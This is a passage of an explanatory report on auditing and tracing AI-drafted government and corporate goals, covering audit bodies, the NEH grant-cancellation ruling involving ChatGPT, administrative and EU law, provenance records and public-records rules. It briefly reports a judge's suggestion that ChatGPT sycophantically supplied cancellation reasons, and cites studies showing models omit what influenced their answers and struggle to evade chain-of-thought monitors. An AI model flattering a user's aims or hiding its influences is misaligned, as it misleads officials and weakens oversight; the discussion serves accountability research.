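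The independent check comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It usually looks at goals after agencies have adopted them, but in 1997 it reviewed 27 draft strategic plans and found that 21 lacked at least one element the act required. In 2002 it judged the US tax agency's filing-season measures by nine attributes. Several, such as clarity, reliability and a measurable target, resemble the South African criteria. Another, balance, requires a set of measures to cover an organization's different priorities so that staff don't pursue one at the expense of the rest. Used alone, the repairs target would fail that test because its only measure rewards speed.

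GAO can recommend a better measure or tell Congress that a program isn't working, so it can come closer to judging the merits than New Zealand's plan auditors are allowed to. But it can't compel an agency to change a goal, and Congress and the president still decide what agencies are for.

The 1993 act also has an unusual rule that only federal employees may draft strategic and performance plans, work it treats as inherently governmental. Congress presumably had contractors in mind. The act's wording doesn't settle whether an employee who asks Gemini for five performance goals and pastes in the best three has "drafted" them, but the rule at least gives a federal auditor a reason to ask who wrote a goal. It doesn't cover regulations, so it would not apply to those that the Transportation Department wants Gemini to draft.

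### Boards and internal auditors

A company's board usually approves the strategy, the budget and the targets that determine executives' bonuses before they take effect. Directors can reject a goal simply because they think it unwise, and the board has more freedom to judge a goal on its merits than any other body described here.

But the board is the approver, and a goal audit has to be independent of the approver. Directors also depend on papers that managers prepare. A director who receives one proposed target, with a polished case for it, is in much the same position as the repairs manager reading the assistant's draft. Any director can ask who wrote the target and what the alternatives were, but it is up to the directors whether anyone does.

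Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check an organization's controls and report to its board, which gives them some independence from management. New global standards from their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), took effect in January 2025. They require an auditor reviewing an activity to assess whether the board and managers have adequate criteria for judging if it has met its objectives. At the repairs office, an auditor could use this requirement to object that "closed" has no definition. Objecting that the city should care more about severity would be a bigger step, and her employer might not welcome it.

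The American bank Wells Fargo shows how much can go wrong when internal auditors check the controls around a target but not the target itself. The bank pressed branch staff to sell several products to each customer, and some staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank's independent directors investigated and reported in 2017 that the internal auditors had tested the controls for catching such misconduct and generally found them effective. The auditors did not think it was their job to look for the root cause, which the directors found was largely the sales culture and its goals. The case did not involve AI. It also suggests that an auditor's independence is of limited use if the auditor does not question the goal.

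The IIA's separate framework for auditing AI, updated in 2024, deals mainly with how organizations govern and manage their AI systems. An auditor following it could list the repairs office's assistant, check who has access to it and confirm that a manager reviews its output, all without opening the plan the assistant helped to write. A second auditor might test the plan's targets without knowing that the assistant existed. To audit the objective, one of them would have to do both jobs, or the two would have to share their findings.

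### Asking who drafted it

Neither South Africa's 22 criteria nor the factors Heffernan lists for New Zealand's auditors cover who wrote a target. This is understandable, since a poor measure is just as poor whoever proposed it. Auditors who asked only about AI might also encourage managers to hide their use of it, while overlooking careless human drafts.

A reader can rarely tell from a document whose idea a goal was. In the same meeting papers in which councils asked for lighter audits, Wairoa District Council proposed, with a page of statistics, that LGNZ lobby for new powers over vape shops. The links in the proposal's list of sources carry a tag that ChatGPT adds to links it gives its users. Somebody probably used ChatGPT to find the statistics, which is a reasonable way to use it. As with the disputed items in Fulton County, the evidence doesn't show whose idea the proposal was.

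Auditors could add one criterion for every target, whoever drafted it. The organization should be able to name the person who chose the measure and the level, and show what that person relied on. A manager who had copied the number from an assistant or a neighboring city would have nothing to show. Asking this before approval, for a sample of the most important targets, would add little to the costs that councils complain about, and would give a manager who couldn't answer time to find out whether 14 days was a good target.

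## What does the law require of the person who approves?

In May 2026 a federal court in New York ruled that the US government had unlawfully cancelled more than 1,400 grants for books, archives, museums and research. ChatGPT had supplied many of the reasons for the cancellations, and the official whose name appeared on the cancellation letters didn't know it. Few courts have looked so closely at how an official came to approve an AI system's work, though the case concerned grants rather than goals.

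### The humanities grants

The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), whose chairperson awards them with advice from a council of private citizens. Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) reconstructed the cancellations from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. In early 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. NEH staff rated each grant made under President Biden for connections to these subjects. Then Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the president's cost-cutting unit. Neither had previously worked in government or reviewed a humanities project.

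Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel, particularly among those NEH staff had marked as unconnected to DEI. For each of 1,162 short grant descriptions, he asked ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told it to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications.

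ChatGPT answered yes for a project to preserve radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity, equity and inclusion. It also answered yes for an edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome, a history of the plastics industry's influence on building codes, and repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany.

Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, received lists with these answers in a column headed "DEI Rationale". Nobody told him where they came from. On 31 March, Fox wrote to him about "pressure from the top", which Cavanaugh later admitted was a tactic to hurry him. The next day McDonald asked DOGE to spare any project whose rationale showed no connection to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff wrote the letters, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from addresses outside the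 agency. McDonald later testified that the final decision had been his, but he could not explain why some grants had survived.

The judge found an "utter lack of reasoning" in many of ChatGPT's rationales. She suggested that the model may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to satisfy him. That would be a kind of sycophancy, but it is a guess. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked whether each project related to diversity "at all", and a great many projects about people do. The government could not name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale, so his known override rate was zero.

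The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. The judge replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. A court would probably reject the same defense from an official who approves a machine-drafted objective.

### What decided the case

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds, none of which was the use of AI itself. First, the government had violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants for the views it thought they expressed. Second, it had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because the review relied on classifications such as race, religion and sex, as the law firm LCW explains in *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process* (2026). Third, DOGE had no authority over the grants, since Congress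 had given that power to NEH's chairperson. McDonald's name on the letters did not change this: "His signature did not transform DOGE's decision into an NEH decision".

The grantees also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary because nobody had considered the grants individually. The judge did not decide that claim, so the ruling leaves open whether an official may rely on a chatbot's one-sentence answer. Fox would still have broken the law if he had read every application and produced the same list for the same reasons. The ruling would not clearly have stopped McDonald from using ChatGPT to summarize reports and then acting on lawful grounds of his own.

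The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The order requires the government to withdraw the cancellations. The Authors Guild (2026), one of the winning plaintiffs, explains that the order does not require immediate payment. Grantees may have to claim the money in another court.

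The president chose the goal of ending DEI grants, and ChatGPT applied it. Fox had left DEI undefined, so ChatGPT's answers determined what the goal meant in practice, including whether it covered the Boston Pops. The repairs office could make the same mistake if it adopted "fix serious faults first" and relied on the assistant to classify faults as serious.

The ruling on authority is less useful against an approver who has the power to refuse but never considers using it. McDonald objected and DOGE overruled him, whereas Kingsland's council could have rejected the data center ordinance that ChatGPT drafted, and nobody prevented its members from doing so. An approver who never considers refusing has broken a different rule, if any.

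### The one who decides must hear

The closest American rule comes from *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a US Supreme Court case about fees at livestock markets. The opinion is best known for the sentence "The one who decides must hear." The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum rates for firms that traded animals at the markets, and the law required a hearing first. The firms alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and knew about the case only from talking to his employees. Lower-court judges struck out these allegations, but the Supreme Court restored them.

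The Secretary could hear a case without sitting through every session. The Court accepted that assistants could collect, sift and analyze the evidence, as long as he considered it before he decided. This seems to allow an AI summary, provided that it is accurate and the official reads it. The Court also held that the Secretary's own account of his procedure did not prove that he had followed the law. By the same reasoning, a statement in the minutes that members "carefully considered" a draft would be weak proof that they had.

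The case returned to the Court in 1938 as the second *Morgan v. United States*. By then it had emerged that the Secretary had met privately with the government's own prosecutors and then adopted findings they drafted. The firms had no reasonable opportunity to learn the government's claims and answer them. The Court called this "a vital defect". Officials may still sign what others write, since the defect lay in taking one side's draft without letting the other side respond. A chatbot is not normally a party to the dispute, so a closer parallel would be an assistant supplied by a paving firm that would profit from the target.

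Morgan is difficult to enforce. In a 1941 sequel, the Court said that the Secretary should never have had to testify about how he reached his decision. Since then, judges have generally presumed that officials considered what they were supposed to consider, and have allowed questioning only in unusual circumstances, such as strong signs of bad faith. The humanities case became one of the exceptions. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI or explained how anyone had chosen the grants. After the judge ordered a proper search, it produced about 3,700 more, which included the record's first references to ChatGPT.

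The doctrine is also narrow. It grew out of hearings that a statute required, and the 1938 opinion (OpenJurist copy) describes the hearing as something "the statute made a prerequisite to a valid order". No statute requires the repairs manager to hold a hearing before adopting a 14-day target, so Morgan is a sensible standard for an auditor to use but probably not a legal requirement.

### Reasons for a rule

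US federal agencies have a broader duty when they write regulations. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally has to publish its proposal, consider the public's comments and state the rule's basis and purpose. Judges can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. The insurer State Farm had brought the case after the federal car-safety agency dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had found that most manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts that drivers could detach. The Court held that the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags.

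This requirement is close to what a goal auditor asks about alternatives. If an AI assistant proposes one inspection interval for aircraft parts and staff adopt it without considering an obvious alternative, a court could strike down the rule regardless of who or what drafted it. The agency would have to explain how the facts support the interval, and saying that the model suggested it would not do so.

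An assistant can also write the explanation for a decision, which is harder for a court to deal with. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it found the reason contrived. Agencies owe the public "genuine justifications", a phrase McMahon quotes from that case. If Transportation Department officials chose a rule and then had Gemini write the preamble, it might not meet that standard, though agency lawyers could write such explanations before Gemini existed. Officials may sign an explanation they didn't write, but they must actually hold the reasons it gives, and judges will seldom see evidence that they don't.

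The Transportation Department's former acting chief AI officer and some of its rule writers have criticized the Gemini plan, but no court seems to have ruled yet on whether an agency may let AI draft a regulation. The closest ruling is probably Judge Cooper's order pausing the new criteria for teenage pregnancy prevention grants, in which he criticized references that appeared to be invented. He didn't need to establish how the references were produced to object to them.

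### A score that counts as a decision

European law has gone further in regulating automated decisions, but it focuses on the person a decision affects. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organization may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents, and it usually has to offer a human review.

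Green objected that an organization could escape such rules by having someone click a button. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

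The Court was worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant could then ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty under these rules to explain it.

The court considered what determined the result, beyond who signed it, and an auditor who suspects a rubber stamp has to do the same. A high rate of agreement between lenders' decisions and the scores wouldn't be enough to confirm her suspicion, so she could compare applicants with similar finances and different scores to see whether lenders treated them differently.

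The same reasoning does not make the assistant's draft the real decision in the repairs office, even though the manager adopted it unchanged. Article 22 covers decisions about a particular person, based on that person's data, while the 14-day target applies to everyone's potholes. The article might apply later if software used the target to dock one crew member's pay, but by then the city would have been pursuing the target for months.

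### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, ignore or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

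Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that systems be provided to overseers in a way that helps them "remain aware" of it, especially when the system makes recommendations for people to act on. This is an unusually direct response to the psychological research, but awareness is a modest requirement. Warnings helped people sort tissue samples but did not stop a biased writing assistant from shifting its users' opinions. The article doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could train its staff about automation bias without ever testing whether they find a planted flaw.

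The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that select job applicants, influence promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to a person's behavior or traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. If the repairs office bought software that set each crew member a personal quota based on how fast they had worked last year and then rated them against it, that software would very likely be high-risk. An assistant that proposes a single target for the whole office probably would not be, although the target shapes everybody's work and might be the reason for the quotas. The Act also exempts some systems on the list that only perform narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile individuals.

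None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including workplace uses. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

### Britain and platform work

Britain has replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions have been in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. An organization judging whether a person's role was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act sets no minimum amount of checking, but it lets ministers say more in regulations.

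The Act also allows many more solely automated decisions than before, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. In return, organizations must tell people about significant decisions, let them respond, and give them a way to contest the result and get a human to intervene. Organizations therefore have less reason to use a token reviewer, and the new wording makes one less useful for avoiding the rules. The wording still applies only to decisions that significantly affect a particular person, so the Act does not require meaningful human involvement when a council adopts a machine-drafted target.

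The EU's Platform Work Directive protects couriers, drivers and others who find work through apps. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, these workers are in a weak position because they generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company.

The directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, give them the authority to override decisions, and protect them from dismissal or other punishment for doing so. Training can't replace that protection, because a reviewer who fully understands automation bias may still approve everything if rejections displease their manager.

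The directive comes closer than the other European rules to regulating the choice of a goal. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how its systems' individual decisions affect workers, with the workers' representatives taking part. It must also tell workers the main factors its systems use and how much weight each one gets. If a delivery app gives speed four times the weight of safety, couriers should be able to find that out. But the platform can keep that weighting unless it breaks another law.

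### Directors who rely on advice

Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law governs what their directors must do before approving a strategy or a target. Section 141(e) of the state's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on information from officers, employees and board committees. They may also rely on "any other person" if the company selected that person with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the person's professional or expert competence.

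A chatbot is not an officer or an employee, and lawyers don't ordinarily call software a person. Directors who adopted a revenue target from a chatbot would therefore have difficulty claiming this protection, though no Delaware court seems to have settled the question. They could argue that a saved AI report is a company record, but that reading would let a board avoid the conditions on competence and careful selection by saving any stranger's advice to a company folder.

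More often, someone such as the finance chief will present the target that an AI assistant drafted, and the directors can say that they relied on the finance chief. That seems reasonable if they believe the finance chief checked the target, but much less so if they know the finance chief copied it from the chat window to the slide without checking it.

In Delaware's best-known case on careless approval, the board of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, agreed in 1980 to sell the company for $55 a share after a meeting of about two hours. The directors relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom. They had no written valuation of the company and did not find out how he had arrived at the price. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent. Although $55 was well above the market price, that did not excuse them from finding out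 how it had been set.

The legislature soon softened the effect by letting companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Delaware judges also rarely question the merits of a decision by an informed and disinterested board. Directors who approve a foolish target are therefore usually safe from a lawsuit if they understood it, and even those who didn't may never have to pay damages.

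### Should the law reach the choice of a goal?

A loan applicant in Berlin may be entitled to have a person reconsider an automated refusal. A resident who waits months for a repair because the city's target rewards quick jobs usually has no similar right to have anyone reconsider that target, which affects the whole city rather than one person.

The humanities litigation divided in the same way. Grantees could sue over their cancelled grants, but in 2025 McMahon dismissed the claims about closed programs and staff cuts. The closures and staff cuts did more to change the agency's purpose than the cancelled grants did. The American Council of Learned Societies and two other scholarly associations appealed, with argument due on 29 May 2026, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026).

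American law has long had a justification for treating general policies differently. In 1915 the Bi-Metallic Investment Company, which owned property in Denver, complained to the Supreme Court that it had been given no hearing before Colorado officials raised the valuation of all the city's taxable property by 40%. The Court held that the company wasn't entitled to one, because a government could not function if everyone affected by a general rule had a right to argue against it in person. It said that people protect themselves against such rules through their power over those who make them.

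This is a serious argument against extending AI oversight rules to objectives. Voters can remove a council, and courts would be poor judges of whether 14 days is a reasonable wait for a streetlight. A rule for "AI-drafted" goals would also have to say whether it covers a manager who wrote the target and asked a chatbot to shorten the sentence. If it did, it would cover nearly every goal, and if it didn't, managers would say they had only asked for help with the wording. A small city might also spend more on the paperwork than a bad target would cost it.

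But the argument from Denver depends on voters being able to tell that somebody made a choice. Kingsland's council members did not know that ChatGPT had written most of the ordinance they were praising, and residents could hardly hold them to account for choices they hadn't noticed themselves. A bad target may also harm thousands of people, but each too little to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile. These are reasons for some check before approval, when the number is easy to change.

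The duty to give reasons would be a better model for such a requirement than Article 14. Under a copy of Article 14, the repairs manager would be trained to oversee the assistant and able to switch it off, but could still approve the same target. A city could instead require whoever approves its most important targets to state what each is for, which alternative they rejected, and what evidence they relied on, whether or not AI was involved. Courts could enforce the duty to give these answers and leave voters to judge the merits of the targets.

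Federal agencies already do something like this for regulations. Their explanations can grow to hundreds of pages as lawyers try to anticipate every challenge, and rules can take years to finish. To avoid this, a city would need to keep its explanation to half a page. The manager could have the assistant write the explanation too, so someone on the council would still have to ask in the meeting why it should be 14 days.

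## How can an objective be traced to its origins?

A council member who asks in the meeting why the deadline is 14 days can get an answer from the manager. An auditor who asks two years later may find that the manager has moved to another city and nobody kept the chat. She would still have the approved plan, but it wouldn't show whether the manager had spent a month choosing the target or a minute copying it.

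To reconstruct how a city arrived at a target drafted by an AI model, an auditor needs the manager's request, the model's name and version, and the documents the manager gave it. She also needs the options the model produced, the changes people made, the reason for the choice, and the approver's name with the date. Saving these records takes little effort when the target is set, but recovering them later may be impossible, because vendors retire old models and people forget why they chose a number.

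### Linking a target to its purpose

Software engineers have a similar problem with requirements, the statements of what a system must do. *TraceLLM* (2026) defines requirements traceability as the ability to follow a requirement backward to its origins and forward through development and use. Each requirement should link to a source, such as a user's need or a higher-level specification, and to the design and tests that depend on it, according to *Leveraging Graph-RAG and Prompt Engineering to Enhance LLM-Based Automated Requirement Traceability* (2024).

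For the repairs office, the chain might be:

residents' complaints about dangerous streets → streets that people can use safely → close 90% of repair requests within 14 days → crews' rota and paving contract

If the council later changes the deadline, the forward link from the target to the rota and the contract shows what else has to change. An auditor would question the link between safe streets and the 14-day target. Anyone writing that link down would have to explain how closing requests quickly makes streets safer, and might notice that it often doesn't.

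Engineers often neglect the links from requirements back to people's needs. *Pre-Requirement Specification Traceability* (Ravichandar, Arthur and Pérez-Quiñones) attributes this to the gap between needs, which people express in everyday language, and requirements, which are formal and technical. Similarly, a city can easily connect a 14-day deadline to a rota, but "safe streets" is much harder to connect to any number.

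Engineers have also learned not to leave this work until the end. *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (2026) cites an earlier argument that traceability belongs in the daily workflow, and adds that nobody can ask an AI agent afterwards to explain the decisions behind its code. The manager could still reopen the chat and ask why the assistant chose 14 days, but the assistant would write a new explanation from the text of the conversation, much as a stranger could.

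### Recording who did what

Provenance standards describe how people and software produced something. The best known is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) describes PROV's three main parts. Entities are things, such as a document or a dataset. Activities create or change entities. Agents are the people, organizations or software with some responsibility for an activity.

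In one example, a blogger, Betty, suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She uses the provenance record to trace the article to the chart, then to the government dataset and list of regions used to make it. The record also names Derek, who compiled the chart on behalf of Chart Generators Inc. Betty can then check the data or ask Derek about it.

In PROV's notation, part of the record for the repairs target would look like this:

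```
used(drafting, request, -)
used(drafting, neighborPlan, -)
wasGeneratedBy(draft, drafting, -)
wasAssociatedWith(drafting, assistant, -)
used(approval, draft, -)
wasGeneratedBy(target, approval, -)
wasAssociatedWith(approval, manager, -)
actedOnBehalfOf(manager, city)
```

The assistant produced a draft from the manager's request and a neighboring city's plan. The manager, acting for the city, then produced an approved target from the draft. The hyphens stand for optional details, such as the time, that the record leaves out. PROV treats each version of a document as a separate entity, so the draft and the approved target stay distinct even if their wording is identical. This is helpful here because drafting and approval are separate acts by different agents.

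PROV has no built-in roles, so the city would have to add its own labels, such as "drafter" and "approver". The last two lines would be the same if the manager had signed without reading.

Researchers have since extended PROV to AI systems. *PROV-AGENT* (2025), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, adds prompts, responses and decisions to the PROV model and captures them in near real time as AI agents do scientific work. A city might need a system this elaborate if several agents passed a draft plan between them, but it doesn't need one for a single chat window.

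### A record for the repairs target

Most managers will never write PROV notation. A form of ten lines could hold the same information, along with the purpose and reasons that engineers would want. If the repairs manager filled it in honestly, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Draft a target for next year's repairs plan", 12 November, 10:14 | Machine |
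| Model | Product, exact version and settings | Machine |
| Material supplied | Last year's plan and a neighboring city's plan; no repair records | Machine, except for calls and paper |
| Draft | Close 90% of repair requests within 14 days | Machine |
| Alternatives | None offered | Machine for the chat; person for anything considered elsewhere |
| Edits | None | Machine |
| Aim it serves | Blank | Person |
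| Evidence for 90% and 14 days | Not known | Person |
| Reason for choosing it | "Looked reasonable" | Person |
| Approval | Repairs manager, 12 November, 10:31 | Machine for the account and time; person for the decision |

Software could fill in most of the form without asking anyone. A goal audit depends most on the three fields that only a person can fill in, and here they are almost empty. An auditor could see in a minute that the manager had no evidence for the figures, and so could a council member if the form reached the council before the vote.

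A machine could suggest a good aim or reason, but somebody with authority would have to adopt it as the city's own. The form should therefore show who wrote the words and who accepted them.

### What a log can't explain

The log shows that the assistant had the neighboring city's plan. Suppose that plan also has a 14-day deadline. The assistant may have copied the deadline or produced the same number independently. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing AI agents, distinguishes what influenced an output from what supports it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. The neighboring plan could likewise have influenced the draft without being evidence that 14 days suits this city.

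Asking a model why it drafted an objective may not reveal the objective's origins, because the reasons it gives need not be the causes of its output. Turpin and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by giving GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions and wrote plausible reasoning to support it. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for such biased answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

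Later models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but these often omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. A neighboring city's deadline in an attached file is a similar hint, so a model may use it in an objective without mentioning it.

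These experiments used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current assistants. Written reasoning can be more revealing on harder tasks. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models had trouble hiding what they were doing when they needed the written steps to do it. But a model needs hardly any reasoning to propose a target such as "90% within 14 days". Written reasoning also becomes less revealing as models learn to solve harder problems without writing out their steps, and many products show users only a summary of it.

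An auditor can learn more by running the request again with one thing changed. Suppose she gives the same model the original request and files 50 times, and it proposes 14 days in 45 of them. She then removes the neighboring city's plan, and it proposes 14 days in only 10 of 50 runs. The plan raised the rate by

45/50 − 10/50 = 70 percentage points,

with a 95% interval of roughly 56 to 84 points. If about 10 of the first 45 would have come out at 14 days anyway, at least 35 of the 45, or 78%, depended on the plan. She still can't be certain about the one draft the manager received, but she would have good grounds for thinking that the deadline came from next door.

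This test requires the exact request, files, settings and model version, which is the best reason to log them. It can't be run once the vendor has withdrawn the model, so for an important target she should run it before approval or soon after. The test explains only the draft, so she has to ask the manager why the city adopted it.

People's explanations aren't fully reliable either. Like some participants in Wunderlich and colleagues' Olympic experiment, the manager may not know what influenced the choice.

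But even if the manager's reason is a poor explanation of how the target came about, it is useful in a way the model's isn't, because by signing it the manager commits the city to a claim that others can check. If the manager cites last year's resident survey on the form, an auditor can check whether the survey supports 14 days. If it doesn't, the city has to find another reason or another target.

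### What public bodies have to keep

On 21 August 2026 William Fischer, the US government's acting chief records officer, sent federal agencies the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under the guidance, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. A prompt or an answer can become one, depending on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it for a decision, circulating it or putting it into an agency system.

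In one of the guidance's examples, an employee asks an AI system some early questions for a white paper and leaves its logging feature on in case she needs the answers. She then changes the paper's focus and never uses or shares them, so the chat is probably not a record. In another, a security department saves the log of an employee's AI use and relies on it in an investigation, which makes the log a record.

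If a federal office had adopted the repairs target, the approved plan would be a record. The prompt probably would be too, if staff saved it in an agency system and circulated it or used it for more than their own convenience. But if the manager had asked for five targets and dropped four of them in a private chat, those four would look like uncirculated preliminary drafts, which agencies generally don't have to keep. Even a chat that counts as a record may be "intermediary", meaning that staff used it to create a later record, and the agency can destroy it once that later record exists.

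An agency could therefore follow the guidance and still leave an auditor unable to tell what the alternatives were. The auditor could point out that agencies must also document how they formulate "basic policies and decisions", which arguably includes the options they rejected. However, each agency decides what counts as a record.

The Archives has a reasonable case for not keeping everything, since millions of chats by federal employees about formatting and meeting notes would be expensive to store and tedious to search. The rules could still make an exception for chats that led to an adopted goal, which are far fewer. The Department of the Army (2025) had already gone further in one respect by making the owners of its AI systems responsible for capturing the records those systems generate, explicitly including prompts.

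Telling readers that AI wrote a document is separate from keeping a record of the chat that produced it. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires organizations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The requirement doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Most official plans will formally meet that condition, so a cursory review might be enough to avoid disclosure.

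A label would help only a little because, as with San Jose's budget, readers still wouldn't know how much the AI had decided. They would learn more from a note of what staff had checked.

### Asking for officials' chats

The public can sometimes get the logs through freedom-of-information laws, as happened in Kingsland. Media lawyer Steve Zansberg reviews the American disputes in the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026). Records from Washington State showed that half of the Bellingham mayor's letter seeking state money for a Native American tribe came word for word from ChatGPT. The Texas transportation department also released many of its employees' chats.

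Others have refused. Colorado Springs withheld its mayor's chats as "work product" for elected officials and as part of the city's deliberations. The federal housing department, HUD, withheld more than 100 documents about how a DOGE team used AI to find regulations to change or eliminate, according to Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation. HUD relied partly on the deliberative process privilege, which lets agencies keep candid pre-decision discussions private. Democracy Forward, a legal group, has sued HUD and the State Department for records of their AI use.

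By September 2026 no court had published a ruling on whether these laws cover officials' chatbot conversations. Zansberg thinks the laws generally should cover chats about public business. Harper warns that if a prompt counts as deliberation, agencies could hide almost any policy they used AI to work on.

The privilege exists so that staff can give frank advice without worrying how it will look in a newspaper. Staff who use a chatbot might have the same worry. A manager who expects every prompt to be published may stop asking what is wrong with the city's preferred target, which is one of the more useful questions to ask a chatbot. One compromise would be to give the auditor the whole chat in confidence and publish the completed form, including the alternatives and the reasons.

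The British rules are clearer. Under the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, the prompts public staff write for work and the information they generate with AI are subject to the Freedom of Information Act. If the tool keeps past conversations, the authority must search them when a request covers them. The authority can't withhold an AI answer merely because it contains a mistake. The regulator also tells authorities to move official material from the tool to their own records system and decide how long to keep it.

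People who have a right to request chats may still not get them. In January 2025 somebody requested the entire ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. His department refused the next month because the export mixed personal and official chats, and separating them would have exceeded the limit of £600, or 24 hours' work (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025). The department offered to answer a narrower request for the prompts and responses from his official role. That March, New Scientist obtained some of his official chats, in which Kyle asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

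### Cost, privacy and privilege

Most of the work in Kyle's case came from sorting the chats afterwards. At two minutes per session, sorting the 1,974 sessions of Kingsland's city manager into official and personal would take about 66 hours, nearly three times the British limit. If a city adopts 40 important targets a year and a manager instead spends 15 minutes on the human part of the form for each one, the total is 10 hours. A work account used only for work would save even more time.

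Logs can also contain private information that should not be published. A manager who pastes in residents' complaints may include names, addresses and medical details. In lawsuits, courts tend to handle this by removing identities and restricting who sees the material, as they did in a dispute over ChatGPT logs that Spencer Fane's *Prompts and Production* describes. A city can do the same when it gives logs to its auditor, though it would be better not to paste in the names.

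Legal privilege may not protect officials' chats with an AI model. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that a defendant named Heppner could not withhold his conversations with Claude under attorney-client privilege. Two of the reasons, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI*, were that Claude "is not an attorney" and that Heppner had not shown that the chats were confidential. The ruling concerned a client using a publicly available tool on his own. A city attorney who used a secure system to prepare legal advice would have a stronger claim, but a manager asking for a repairs target would not.

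### When the form becomes a formality

Managers can fill in the form after the decision, have the assistant write the reasons, or save only the chat that makes them look careful. Software can prevent some of this by recording when each field was written and saving every session on the work account. It can also compute a hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters one character of the record. If the council's clerk keeps the hash from the day of approval, an auditor can later check whether the record has changed. Wang and colleagues found that few systems for tracing AI agents are reported to have any such protection against tampering.

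A hash proves that nobody changed the record after approval, but not that the reason recorded in it is true. The auditor therefore has to pick a few records at random and check a fact in each. If the manager wrote that the crew leader thought 14 days was achievable, the auditor can call the crew leader to confirm it.

The form should also accept "not known" as an answer, because that is more useful to an auditor than a fluent explanation of "14 days" that nobody at the city believes. If the software requires text in every box, the manager will type something, or ask the assistant to, in order to submit the plan.

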